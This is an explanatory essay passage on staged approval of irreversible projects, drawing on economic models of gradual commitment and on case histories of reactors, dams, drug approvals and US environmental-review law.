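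Because contributions are irreversible, a partner who is cheated cannot withdraw their own and can only refuse to contribute more. If both partners gave everything on the first day, they would have nothing left to withhold, so neither could deter the other from cheating.

Suppose a full contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 in every period and raises the other partner's by 2, and each partner values the next period at nine-tenths of the present one. If both contribute fully from the start, each gains 1 per period, worth 10 in total. But a partner who holds back while the other contributes fully gets 2 per period forever, worth 20, so both would hold back. If contributions were reversible, a partner who held back would get 2 once and nothing afterwards, so both could safely cooperate in full from the start.

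In Lockwood and Thomas's model, the partners do best by raising their contributions gradually. With these figures, both give 44 per cent of a full contribution in the first period, 69 per cent in the second, 83 in the third and 90 in the fourth, approaching 100 without reaching it. At every step, a partner who held back would gain exactly as much as they would lose in future increases from the other. A partner who is cheated at the first step loses 0.44 per period, compared with 1 if they had given everything. If the cheating starts at the second step, they still receive slightly more than they give.

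If the partners in this example valued the next period at half the present one or less, neither would contribute anything, even gradually. The example also assumes that benefits rise steadily up to full cooperation and then stop rising. If the payoffs change smoothly instead, contributions level off below the best level, because the last increases would bring almost no joint gain and each partner would still be tempted to hold back. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, where the partners value the next period at eight-tenths of the present one, contributions start at 40 per cent of the best level and approach 80 per cent.

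Irreversibility makes cooperation harder in this model, and the partners contribute in steps to cope with it. Lockwood and Thomas found that the partners do better if they can withdraw a small part of their contributions. This makes cheating more profitable, but it increases the punishment for cheating even more.

A company that wants to flood a valley for a reservoir might promise to build the villagers new houses on the hillside, when no court would enforce the promise. Once the valley was full, the company would have no reason to build. The authority might therefore refuse to let the reservoir fill all at once, but allow the water to rise by one metre for every ten houses built. It would be approving in stages what it had refused to approve at once, but it refused only because it feared that the company would cheat. It wanted the complete exchange from the start. If it had never wanted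 the valley flooded, whatever the company offered, it would have no such reason to allow the first metre. The authority also has to stop the water rising when the company stops building, because otherwise the company would have no reason to build the rest.

### Reforms that voters can still undo

Voters may agree to try a reform they would reject as a permanent change. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled the large economic reforms in Eastern Europe after communism, when people didn't know whether the reforms would succeed or who would gain from them. In their model, the government chooses the speed and order of reforms. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start than a "big bang", in which the government does everything at once.

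Suppose two reforms are equally likely to succeed together, leaving the average voter better off by 30, or fail together, leaving the voter worse off by 50. If nobody could undo them, the package would be worth −10 on average, and voters would reject it. But if the first reform showed how both would turn out, and voters could then reverse it for a loss of 10, starting would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = +10 on average. These voters would accept the first reform for the same reason that the authority should allow the drilling.

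The order of reforms also affects support for them. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, explained that when reforms depend on each other, a country can't stay halfway. If the first reform goes well, voters may accept a less popular second one to keep what they have gained. Roland advised governments to begin with the reforms most likely to bring good news, because early bad news builds support for going back.

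The same advice can help a government build support for something that voters opposed for good reason. Suppose voters know that the first reform would gain them 20 and the second would cost them 30. They would reject the package, which is worth −10. But once the first reform is in place, it can't survive without the second, and reversing it would cost 15. Voters then approve the second reform because losing 10 is better than losing 15, much as the authority approved the flooding once the foundation was built. They approve it even though they have learned nothing new in its favor. A government that wanted the second reform would therefore have a reason not to mention it at the start.

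Dewatripont and Roland advise creating "constituencies" for further reforms. These constituencies may support the next reform because they have seen the last one work, or because they now have something to lose by going back. In the 1993 version of the paper, they also found that gradualism may make reforms harder to reverse later, because it can encourage strong investment. Voters might therefore accept a reform because they can undo it, then find after a few years of investment that they no longer can.

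A government that controls the agenda can also get majority approval for plans that hurt the majority. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) showed that it can do this by threatening to find a different majority for its next proposal. For example, a government facing three equal groups of workers might ask the first two to accept a cut of 10 each. If they refuse, it will choose one of those two groups at random next year, take 30 from it and give 5 to each of the others, which will outvote it. Refusing would cost each of the first two groups 12.5 on average, so both vote for the cut. Together they are a majority and could have kept everything by rejecting both proposals, but neither could rely on the other to refuse next year's offer.

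Supporters of rapid reform argued that gradual reform would stall, because a half-finished reform creates groups that profit from it and will block further reform. They wanted governments to use the early period of goodwill to make the change irreversible. Roland thought that making it irreversible could trap a country in a bad system. He also found the argument inconsistent when its supporters claimed that the reforms depended completely on each other. If that were true, a half-finished reform couldn't last, so a country couldn't get stuck with one.

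Experience after communism doesn't clearly favour either side. Roland pointed to China, whose economy grew for twenty years under gradual reforms. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed nearly 30 formerly communist countries and argued that leaders who favoured gradual reform often did so to enrich themselves. It found that most countries that had reformed early were still furthest ahead after more than 25 years. But those countries may also have had more committed or capable governments. China's growth is also weak evidence about consent, because its people couldn't vote the reforms out.

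### What staging needs in order to pay

Deciding in stages is worthwhile only if the authority can learn something from the early steps that could change its decision on the irreversible one. Test holes show whether the rock leaks, but not whether the town's need for water justifies destroying a village. Suppose the village mattered so much that even a dam on sound rock would be worth −20. The authority should then refuse the dam whatever the drilling showed, and the holes would waste 10. If it still approved the dam after the survey found sound rock, that finding would not have addressed the reason for refusing.

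The information also has to arrive before the harm. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2020) studies risky activities that can pass a tipping point. It finds that when they are unlikely to pass it early on, decision-makers tend to increase the activity too quickly, and a precautionary limit set at the beginning can improve the outcome. If the valley's slopes might collapse once the water reached some unknown height, the authority could raise the water metre by metre and see nothing wrong until the slopes gave way.

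An authority that decides in stages must be willing to stop, and stopping must remain practical. If the stages are meant to win consent, people also need to know where the first step is likely to lead and to keep the power to reverse it. Drug trials usually come close to meeting these conditions, since they test the product that the regulator will later have to approve and can end before the drug goes on sale. A dam's foundation meets them much less well because it is expensive to build, hard to remove, and can't show whether anyone should flood the valley. To learn about the rock, the authority can allow test holes and delay the foundation until it has decided whether to flood the valley.

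## What happened when reactors, dams and drugs were approved in stages?

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a question much like the one raised by the dam permits. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed civilian reactors, had let a company start building a nuclear plant before anyone had shown that it would be safe to run. Seven justices held that the Commission could leave the full safety finding until the plant was complete. The other two warned that the Commission would find it very hard to refuse a license to a completed plant.

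### A reactor near Detroit

The Power Reactor Development Company applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers were noncommittal. In August the Commission nevertheless issued, without a public hearing, a provisional permit that allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. To get an operating licence, the company would have to show "reasonable assurance" that the final design didn't endanger the public.

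Three trade unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the Commission concluded that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could probably run safely at the site, but admitted it couldn't yet make a definitive finding about this one. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, the court held that a company needed the same safety findings to build a reactor as to operate it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision a year later.

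Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned partly that reactor designs were changing quickly and that engineers might solve problems that looked insuperable "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". The unions feared that the Commission would later be unable to ignore the company's enormous investment. Brennan replied that the law gave the Commission no authority to consider that investment, as the company and the government had both conceded. The company had known that it was building at its own risk and might lose everything. Before it could operate the plant, the safety advisers would have to report publicly and the unions could demand a hearing. Even then, the company would have to raise the power in steps, with a hearing at each. The Court said it could not assume that these safeguards would fail.

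Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought the law required the safety finding before construction. Once millions had been spent, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He thought this momentum came from more than the money, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

Brennan and Douglas could both have been right, because Brennan was describing what the Commission was entitled to consider and Douglas was predicting what it would do. Under the legal test, the Commission had to refuse a licence to an unsafe reactor even if the reactor would be worth far more than the cost of completing it, which is normally a good reason to finish a half-built project. That is stricter than weighing a dam's water against the valley it would flood. But "reasonable assurance" is a matter of judgment, and an official might still interpret a doubtful test result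 favourably because of the money, without ever mentioning it.

When Congress was writing the law in 1954, Senator Hubert Humphrey feared that the Commission would feel obliged to license a finished plant so that the investment didn't go to waste. Industry witnesses complained to Congress of the opposite risk, that a company could spend a fortune on a reactor and then be unable to run it. They evidently didn't think a licence was automatic, though they may have exaggerated the risk to get a better law.

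The company kept building during the lawsuit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, describes the plant's later history in *Fermi*. By December 1960, four months before the justices heard the case, the company had filled the main cooling system with liquid sodium. It started the reactor, Fermi 1, at low power in August 1963 and received its high-power licence in December 1965. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, loose metal blocked the flow of sodium and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms went off, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. The company restarted it almost four years later and decided in 1972 to close it for good.

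Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, traced the loose metal to a feature that designers had added late to make a meltdown less dangerous. In June 1966, sodium leaving one part of the fuel was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere. By August the gap was 40 to 47 per cent. Workers suspected the thermometers were faulty, moved some fuel to check them, and then restarted the reactor. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, and he judged the workers in hindsight.

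The Commission licensed the reactor, as Douglas had expected, but it would also have done so if the reactor had met the standard, so the licence is weak evidence of momentum. Stronger evidence would be a test result that the Commission accepted from this plant but would have rejected from one not yet under construction. The melting doesn't provide such evidence, because the faulty part came late in the design and the complete review Douglas wanted before construction might never have examined it. The later review could have caught the fault but didn't. The harmless ending doesn't prove that the licence was sound either, because one accident without a release of radiation is little evidence of how the next would have ended.

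The gradual increase in power that Brennan relied on had mixed results. It gave the operators about four months' warning, and the reactor was at only about 15 per cent of full power when the alarms sounded. But the steps could protect people only if someone was willing to stop and investigate the warnings.

### Two finished plants that never opened

New York and Austria each stopped a nuclear plant that was ready to run, although the nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quoted thought nobody in their right mind would stop a plant once the industry had built enough of it.

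The Long Island Lighting Company announced in 1965 that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York. The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) records how its estimates grew.

| Year | Expected cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million | 1977 |
| Final figure | $5.6 billion | mid-1980s (actual) |

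The first estimate, in 1965, was $65 million to $75 million. LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety rules that kept changing. The state commission that regulates electricity prices blamed $1.4 billion of it on management's mistakes and made the stockholders bear that amount. Interest and other financing costs made up about $2 billion of the total.

LILCO received its federal construction permit in 1973. Ten years later, according to Newsday, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that people could not safely evacuate the county after an accident. The county then withdrew from emergency planning. The NRC would not license the plant for full power without an approved evacuation plan, but in 1985 it allowed tests at up to 5 per cent of capacity. LILCO knew that the tests would make parts of the plant radioactive, but it expected a full licence and thought further delay would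 only add to the cost. By the NRC's measure, the reactor used about as much fuel over the next two years as it would have used in two days at full power.

By then LILCO had also lost much of its public support. Customers were angry about the rising cost and the company's slow response to a hurricane in September 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster the following April made them more afraid of the plant. The state legislature set up a public authority with the power to buy LILCO's assets and close Shoreham. In 1988 the authority made three offers for the company, but LILCO's board rejected them all. The same year, Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated a different deal, in which LILCO would hand over the plant for $1 and charge its customers more. The parties signed the final agreement in February 1989.

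The NRC never refused the licence. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported that the NRC had changed its rules in 1987 to let a utility write its own evacuation plan, on the assumption that local governments would help in a real emergency. In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power, two months after LILCO had agreed never to do so. Douglas might have seen this as a regulator removing obstacles to a finished plant. The NRC could also have honestly believed that a county shouldn't be able to veto a safe plant by declining to plan for an accident.

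Local opposition alone would probably not have stopped Shoreham. Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, faced mass protests, lawsuits and a bankruptcy, and neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning. Its owners persisted, and the NRC licensed it in March 1990 by 3 votes to 0, with two members abstaining (Los Angeles Times, *Seabrook Licensed After 20 Yrs*, 1990). The county could delay Shoreham, but the state stopped it by offering LILCO a deal that the company preferred to opening the plant.

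Abandoning Shoreham was expensive, but LILCO had already spent most of the $5.6 billion and would have done so even if the plant had opened. Refusing to let it open added the cost of closing the plant and replacing its electricity, but avoided the cost and risk of running it. The New York State Comptroller put the closure and related property costs, including taxes, at about $965 million. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for Shoreham, much of it towards the construction debt.

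The low-power tests made refusal more expensive. LILCO spent $115 million disposing of contaminated fuel that had run for the equivalent of two days at full power. New York could probably have avoided much of that cost if the NRC had delayed the tests until the evacuation dispute was settled. The permit was small and gave LILCO little information about the main objection, which was that people couldn't get off the island.

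Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used LILCO's long persistence with Shoreham to study escalation by a company, since most earlier research had dealt with individuals. The growing total cost can't establish escalation by itself, because if LILCO always expected to need only a little more money, finishing could have looked sensible at every revision.

Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear plant from opening. Builders broke ground in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, and had completed the plant by 1978 at a cost of 8 billion schillings, according to Meadows (1987). In the Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), the political scientist Herbert Gottweis explains how the vote came about. When the government announced an information campaign to prepare for the opening, scattered groups of opponents joined together and used the campaign for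 their own purposes. The governing Social Democrats supported the plant, but the main opposition party, the People's Party, wouldn't commit itself, which risked leaving the Social Democrats solely responsible for starting it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky failed to win over enough of the opposition in parliament and called a referendum.

On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against opening the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64 per cent. The result reflected party politics as well as views on nuclear power. According to the House of Austrian History's *1974–1978*, Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which made members of the People's Party campaign harder against the plant. He stayed in office after the defeat.

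Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but politicians kept looking for ways to open Zwentendorf, and its owners kept the plant until March 1985, when they agreed to wind up the company. *After the Referendum*, a history on the plant's own website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, including maintenance. If that is comparable with Meadows's figure for construction, keeping the plant and then disposing of it cost 6 billion, three-quarters of what it cost to build. A refusal is usually easier to reverse than an approval, but Austria spent heavily to keep the option of reversing this one.

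In both places, people turned against the plant as it was being built, which is the opposite of gradually getting used to it. Long Island's local leaders gradually withdrew their support, and Austria's opposition grew from local groups into a national movement of perhaps half a million people. Voters might have approved either project at the start. So these cases show that people can stop a finished plant, but they don't clearly show people returning to a refusal they would have given at the start.

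### The race to finish Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, planned to build Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River and flood land that hundreds of families farmed. The reservoir would also cover Chota, once the Cherokees' most sacred town. In August 1973 a biologist, David Etnier, found a three-inch fish called the snail darter near the site. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which barred federal agencies from doing anything likely to threaten the survival of an endangered species.

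The TVA built faster after Etnier's discovery. *Judicial Discretion and the "Sunk Costs" Strategy of Government Agencies* (Cole, 2003) reports that the TVA spent $35 million on the project in the seven years before the discovery and another $67 million in the four years after it, a rise from $5 million a year to almost $17 million. Meanwhile, the TVA objected to official protection for the fish, which delayed the opponents' lawsuit until 1976.

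The trial judge found it "highly probable" that the dam would threaten the snail darter's survival, but refused to stop the work. By then the project had cost more than $78 million, and the TVA said it could not recover $53 million of that. While the opponents appealed, crews worked three shifts a day, six days a week, for several months, using floodlights at night.

Cole calls this a "sunk costs" strategy. American judges deciding whether to halt a project often weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of continuing, so an agency can improve its position by spending money before the hearing. He argues that courts shouldn't count money spent for that purpose. The $53 million was a sunk cost, so it should not have counted regardless of why the agency spent it, but a judge could properly consider how much it had reduced the cost of finishing the dam.

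Cole found a related tactic in an earlier dispute over a highway through Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law allowed a road through a public park only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. Officials approved the highway on both sides of the park and bought land up to its edges. They could then argue that any other route would cost too much.

In the Tellico case, the trial judge weighed the money already spent on the dam against protecting the fish, and let the dam continue. An appeals court ordered the TVA to stop, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1978. According to notes that Cole quotes, Justice Thurgood Marshall told his colleagues privately that "Congress has the right to be a jackass". He meant that the Act protected the fish whatever the dam had cost, and that judges should not weigh the two. This is some support for Brennan's faith in legal rules, because a court stopped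 a nearly finished project by applying a rule that excluded the money spent.

Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, President Carter's economic adviser Charles Schultze, pointed out that although the dam was 95 per cent complete, its benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it plus the value of the land. That comparison left out the money the TVA had already spent.

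Congress had the dam finished anyway. A House member added a clause to a spending bill that exempted the dam from the laws blocking it, and the House accepted the clause in under a minute. President Carter signed the bill, and the TVA closed the gates that November. Some members may have wanted to avoid wasting the dam, but others wanted construction and development for Tennessee, and many can't have given the valley much thought. The final approval had full legal force, but it is much harder to say that anyone had weighed the whole project and found it worthwhile.

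The harm to the snail darter that had stopped the dam turned out to be reversible. Biologists moved some of the fish to other rivers and found more living elsewhere. The government took the species off the endangered list in 2022, but the farms and Chota stayed under water.

### Drugs that fail after years of trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug must usually take it through three phases of trials. In Phase I, researchers give it to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe. In Phase II, they test whether it seems to help patients, typically in a group of up to a few hundred. In Phase III, they test this in larger groups, sometimes of thousands. The company then applies for approval to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

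The trade group BIO and two research firms, Informa and QLS, used records of more than 9,000 development programmes to calculate how often drugs passed each stage from 2011 to 2020. The last column applies their rates to 1,000 drugs entering Phase I.

| Stage | Share that passed | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 520 |
| Phase II | 29% | 150 |
| Phase III | 58% | 87 |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 79 |

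About four in ten drugs that reach Phase III get no further, even though a company may have worked on them for a decade. The regulator eventually turns down only one application in eleven. The earlier stages had already removed more than 900 of the 1,000 candidates, so this high approval rate does not show that the regulator approves drugs out of habit. First applications also fail more often than the table suggests. Of 302 applications for new types of drug submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012, the agency approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters in the end (Sacks et al., 2014).

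Companies can stop so late partly because they decide beforehand what would count as failure. Before seeing any results, the researchers running a Phase III trial choose its size and its main measure, such as the number of deaths or heart attacks. In most large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug. A disappointed manager can still argue about the result, but can't easily claim that the trial was meant to test something else.

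It also helps that the people who can recommend stopping often have nothing invested. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on torcetrapib, a drug intended to raise "good" cholesterol, when it tested the drug on 15,000 patients. On 2 December 2006, an independent board monitoring the trial told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the programme that day. The FDA is less clearly independent, since company fees pay for much of its work on drugs. But a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

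Large drug companies expect most of their candidates to fail, so a manager who stops one isn't admitting an unusual failure. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) found evidence that this matters in a comparison of cancer drug companies. Young companies, which often had little else to work on, were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their drugs then did worse. The young companies may have been more optimistic, or their managers may have had more to lose from stopping. Either way, running trials in phases doesn't make a company with only one drug good at stopping its development.

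Completing an early stage also affects the final decision differently for drugs than for dams. A finished foundation mainly gives a reason to complete the dam, because it lowers the remaining cost while the water is worth as much as before. A completed drug trial provides the information that should decide the last step. It may show that the drug doesn't work, and then the drug is worth nothing to patients, however little money remains to be spent.

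### When approval comes before the evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to reverse part of this order. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease because it improves an early sign, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a real benefit. This gives patients some effective drugs years sooner. The company must still run a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better, and in principle the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

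Withdrawal has often been slow. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. In March 2019, the company's confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women showed no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, four years after the trial results.

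The approval had made the trial harder to run. Many American doctors already prescribed the treatment, so women had little reason to join a trial where they might receive a placebo. Only about a quarter of the participants were in the United States, which allowed the company to argue that the results might not apply to American women. An early approval can therefore make it harder to collect evidence for a later refusal, and can give the company grounds to dispute that evidence.

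Makena was an extreme case, but late trials are common. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Confirming trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

Liu and colleagues (2024) studied accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, each for a particular use of a drug. They followed 46 of these approvals for more than five years.

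| Result after more than five years | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Became a regular approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

The FDA gave regular approval to 29 of the 46, but only 20 of the 46 had been shown in a confirming trial to extend patients' lives or improve their quality of life. So at least nine must have received regular approval without that evidence, usually because the drug delayed tumour growth. That can be a reasonable ground for approval, but it means the 29 regular approvals can't all count as successful predictions.

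Liu and colleagues also found that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period. That may partly reflect faster action by the FDA, but a simpler explanation is that slow withdrawals of recent drugs hadn't happened yet. A drug approved in 2019 and withdrawn by 2023, for example, could not have taken more than four years. The older figures may overstate future delays, because Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in December 2022, including a quicker withdrawal procedure and the power to require that the confirming trial start before approval.

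Withdrawing a drug takes it away from people who already use it. Some of them may have improved while taking it and believe it helped, even if a trial shows no difference on average. When the FDA reconsidered Avastin as a treatment for breast cancer, patients told a public hearing in 2011 that the drug was keeping them alive. The FDA withdrew approval for that use, but only after nearly a year of formal proceedings. Patients who might have benefited from an unapproved drug usually can't identify themselves and testify, so the pressure at a withdrawal hearing comes mostly from patients who want to keep the drug.

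Companies can also use accelerated approval after an ordinary application runs into trouble. Biogen stopped two Phase III trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. It later argued that fuller data from one trial showed a benefit. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's outside advisers said this trial couldn't serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 anyway, because the drug removed a protein from the brain. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024. Congressional investigators criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with the company, which suggests that a reviewer's independence can weaken over a long application even if the reviewer has no financial stake in the product.

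### Cases nobody hears about

Shoreham is well known because its owner abandoned it after spending billions, Tellico because a small fish almost stopped it, and Fermi 1 because its fuel melted. Projects that passed every stage and worked, or that failed an early survey and were dropped, rarely lead to a book or a Supreme Court case. Famous cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often early approvals make later ones more likely, just as *Challenger* can't show how often accepting an odd test result leads to disaster.

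A better estimate would start from every project that reached its last decision. In American nuclear licensing, refusals at that point were very rare. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the almost finished Byron plant in Illinois, the first refusal of its kind. After an appeal and more hearings, Byron had a licence by the end of the year. But some companies gave up before the regulator had to decide. Also in January 1984, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which they had described as 97 per cent complete, decided to convert it to burn coal. Counting only the regulator's refusals would leave out Zimmer and make nearly finished reactors seem harder to stop than they were.

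Even a complete list would not show whether the approver would have refused the whole project at the start. Nobody asked Austrians in 1972 whether they wanted Zwentendorf. New York officials in 1965 would surely have refused a plant that would cost $5.6 billion and never open, but LILCO was proposing a working plant for $75 million. Whether approvers would have refused depends on whether we imagine them deciding with the facts available then or those learned later. Many of these projects might have been approved on the early facts, while using the later facts would test the original forecast rather than the effect of small approvals.

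Fermi 1 comes closest to a documented first refusal. The Commission admitted that it couldn't yet find the reactor safe to operate, so it would have had to refuse a construction permit if the law had required that finding first. But it would have refused for lack of evidence, and would have had to treat other new kinds of reactor the same way. By 1961 it had given provisional permits to nine experimental power reactors. After such a refusal, the Commission could properly have approved the reactor if the missing evidence arrived. To know whether it did, one would have to compare what the Commission knew in 1963 with what it said in 1959 it still needed to learn.

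## How can a refusal at the last stage be kept possible?

In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to postpone its full safety finding on the Fermi reactor until the company had built it. But ten years later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Commission couldn't put off considering the environmental effects of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, until the operating licence. The court reasoned that by then, the money spent on construction would have narrowed the Commission's options and made the review "a hollow exercise".

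In between, Congress had passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they carry out, fund or permit a major project that would significantly affect the environment. Yost and Widman, in *The "Action-Forcing" Requirements of NEPA and Ongoing Actions of the Federal Government* (2004), quote the Senate committee's complaint that officials were making important decisions "in small but steady increments" and so repeating old mistakes.

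### Assess the whole before the first binding commitment

The Commission accepted that it owed an environmental impact statement for each test reactor in its breeder programme, but not for the programme as a whole. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the programme needed one too. It reasoned that once the government had spent enough to make a technology commercially viable, the balance of costs and benefits would shift towards using it, just as it shifts towards finishing a dam that is half built. The Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion, and it predicted that by 2000 breeders would generate as much power as all the American plants running at the time of the case. It also expected 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, and a statement about one test reactor would not properly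 weigh that.

The Commission said that assessing the programme would require a crystal ball. The court pointed out that the Commission had already given Congress a cost-benefit analysis that extended past the year 2000 but left out environmental costs.

Deciding when to write the assessment was harder, because an early one is guesswork and a late one, though accurate, can't affect the decision. The court told agencies to ask how likely the technology was to succeed and how soon, how much they already knew about its effects, how far current spending was closing off alternatives, and how severe the effects would be. An agency that decided to wait had to give reasons, and the court suggested that it look again every year or so. By these criteria, the time to assess the dam is after the survey has shown whether the rock leaks and before the money has been spent on the foundation.

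Congress stopped funding the demonstration breeder in 1983, mainly because of its cost and fears about the spread of plutonium, so the programme is poor evidence of what an early assessment can achieve.

The D.C. Circuit soon went further, ruling that a cluster of coal leases and permits on the Northern Great Plains could amount to a regional programme even though the government denied having one (*Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA*, 1975). A dissenting judge warned that a duty to plan so comprehensively would paralyse the government. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that agencies owe a regional impact statement only when they have proposed a regional plan. Agencies still had to consider pending proposals together if their effects would add up, but an agency that never formally proposes the whole plan may never have to assess it.

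An assessment also needs to arrive before people commit themselves, and lawsuits are slow. In *Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), the federal government wanted to auction drilling rights off Georges Bank, in the Atlantic, without updating its environmental impact statement. It argued that the auction harmed nobody because the buyers would need further permits before drilling. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that companies and officials would start planning around the leases, and that each plan would add to a "chain of bureaucratic commitment" that became harder to undo as it grew.

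The First Circuit applied this reasoning again in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on uninhabited Sears Island and a causeway to reach it. A trial judge refused to halt the work during the lawsuit because the state could remove the causeway later. The appeals court thought he should also have considered how likely that was. A causeway might bring businesses and residents to the island, who would then lobby to keep it.

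The First Circuit also explained why momentum matters more under NEPA than under a law protecting hunting and fishing in Alaska. The Alaska law lets a court order an agency to change a harmful project, however far the work has gone. Under NEPA, a court can normally only tell the agency to reconsider, which achieves little if the agency is already committed to the project. Even so, the judges refused to make an injunction automatic, since stopping work may do more harm than letting it continue.

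Maine gave up the terminal in 1996, but the causeway is still there, and in 2024 the state chose the same island for a port to serve offshore wind farms. The judges based their claims about bureaucracies on experience and earlier rulings rather than studies, but the claims are plausible, and this outcome is consistent with them.

The Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency may have to update its assessment if the facts change after the first approval and significant work remains. The case concerned Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, which the Army's engineers had built to about a third of its height. The Court accepted the engineers' decision not to write a new environmental impact statement, but further lawsuits kept the dam unfinished, and in 2008 the engineers cut a gap through it for fish. Yost and Widman, both former lawyers for the White House council that oversees NEPA, argued for a broad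 duty to reassess. Weeks after they published, the Court ruled that approving a land-use plan completes the action, which ends the duty to update the assessment.

### Stop applicants from splitting the project

Segmentation, or splitting one project so that each part is reviewed as if it stood alone, prevents an early assessment of the whole. The D.C. Circuit (2014) considered a case in which a gas company had applied separately for approval of each of four parts of a pipeline upgrade. The regulator had reviewed one part in isolation, although the other three were under construction or awaiting its approval. The court found the four parts "physically, functionally, and financially connected" and held that the regulator should have considered them together.

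American courts often ask whether part of a project would be worth building without the rest. The road passes this test because the farmers want it anyway, but the foundation fails because a wall across a riverbed is useless without a reservoir. The test seems about right, but it gives a company a reason to find some independent use for every part. For example, a foundation that doubled as a footbridge would be harder to challenge.

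In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide where a project ends. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court Reinstates Approval of Uinta Basin Railway* reports that the board's 3,600-page environmental impact statement noted the extra drilling and refining the railway could bring but didn't fully analyse them. The D.C. Circuit thought this inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed its decision without dissent, although three of the eight justices gave separate reasons. Under the majority's reading, an agency must assess its own project's effects, including those that appear later or elsewhere, but need not assess a separate project merely because the first would foreseeably lead to it.

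The law firm Van Ness Feldman quotes the Supreme Court's instruction in Seven County that judges should defer to agencies about "where to draw the line". Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) called the reasoning "remarkably atextual" and driven by policy, but noted an exception for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place", which may still count as one. The Court's example was a ski resort with housing being built next door. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* therefore warns developers that opponents can still bring segmentation claims.

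Under this ruling, a federal agency reviewing the dam should still treat the wall and the lake as one project. It could probably ignore a sawmill a logging firm might open beside the new road, and perhaps a second dam the company hopes to build in ten years.

*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) also made final the White House council's repeal of all its regulations under the act, which had bound every federal agency. The council had concluded that it might lack the power to bind other agencies after President Trump revoked a 1977 order. The repealed regulations included the definition of "connected actions", which *So What*, a law-book chapter on the scope of reviews, treats as the main protection against segmentation. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* (2026) lists what remains as the statute, the Supreme Court's reading of it, and each agency's own procedures.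 The statute still requires an impact statement to identify irreversible commitments of federal resources, so agencies can't ignore such commitments altogether.

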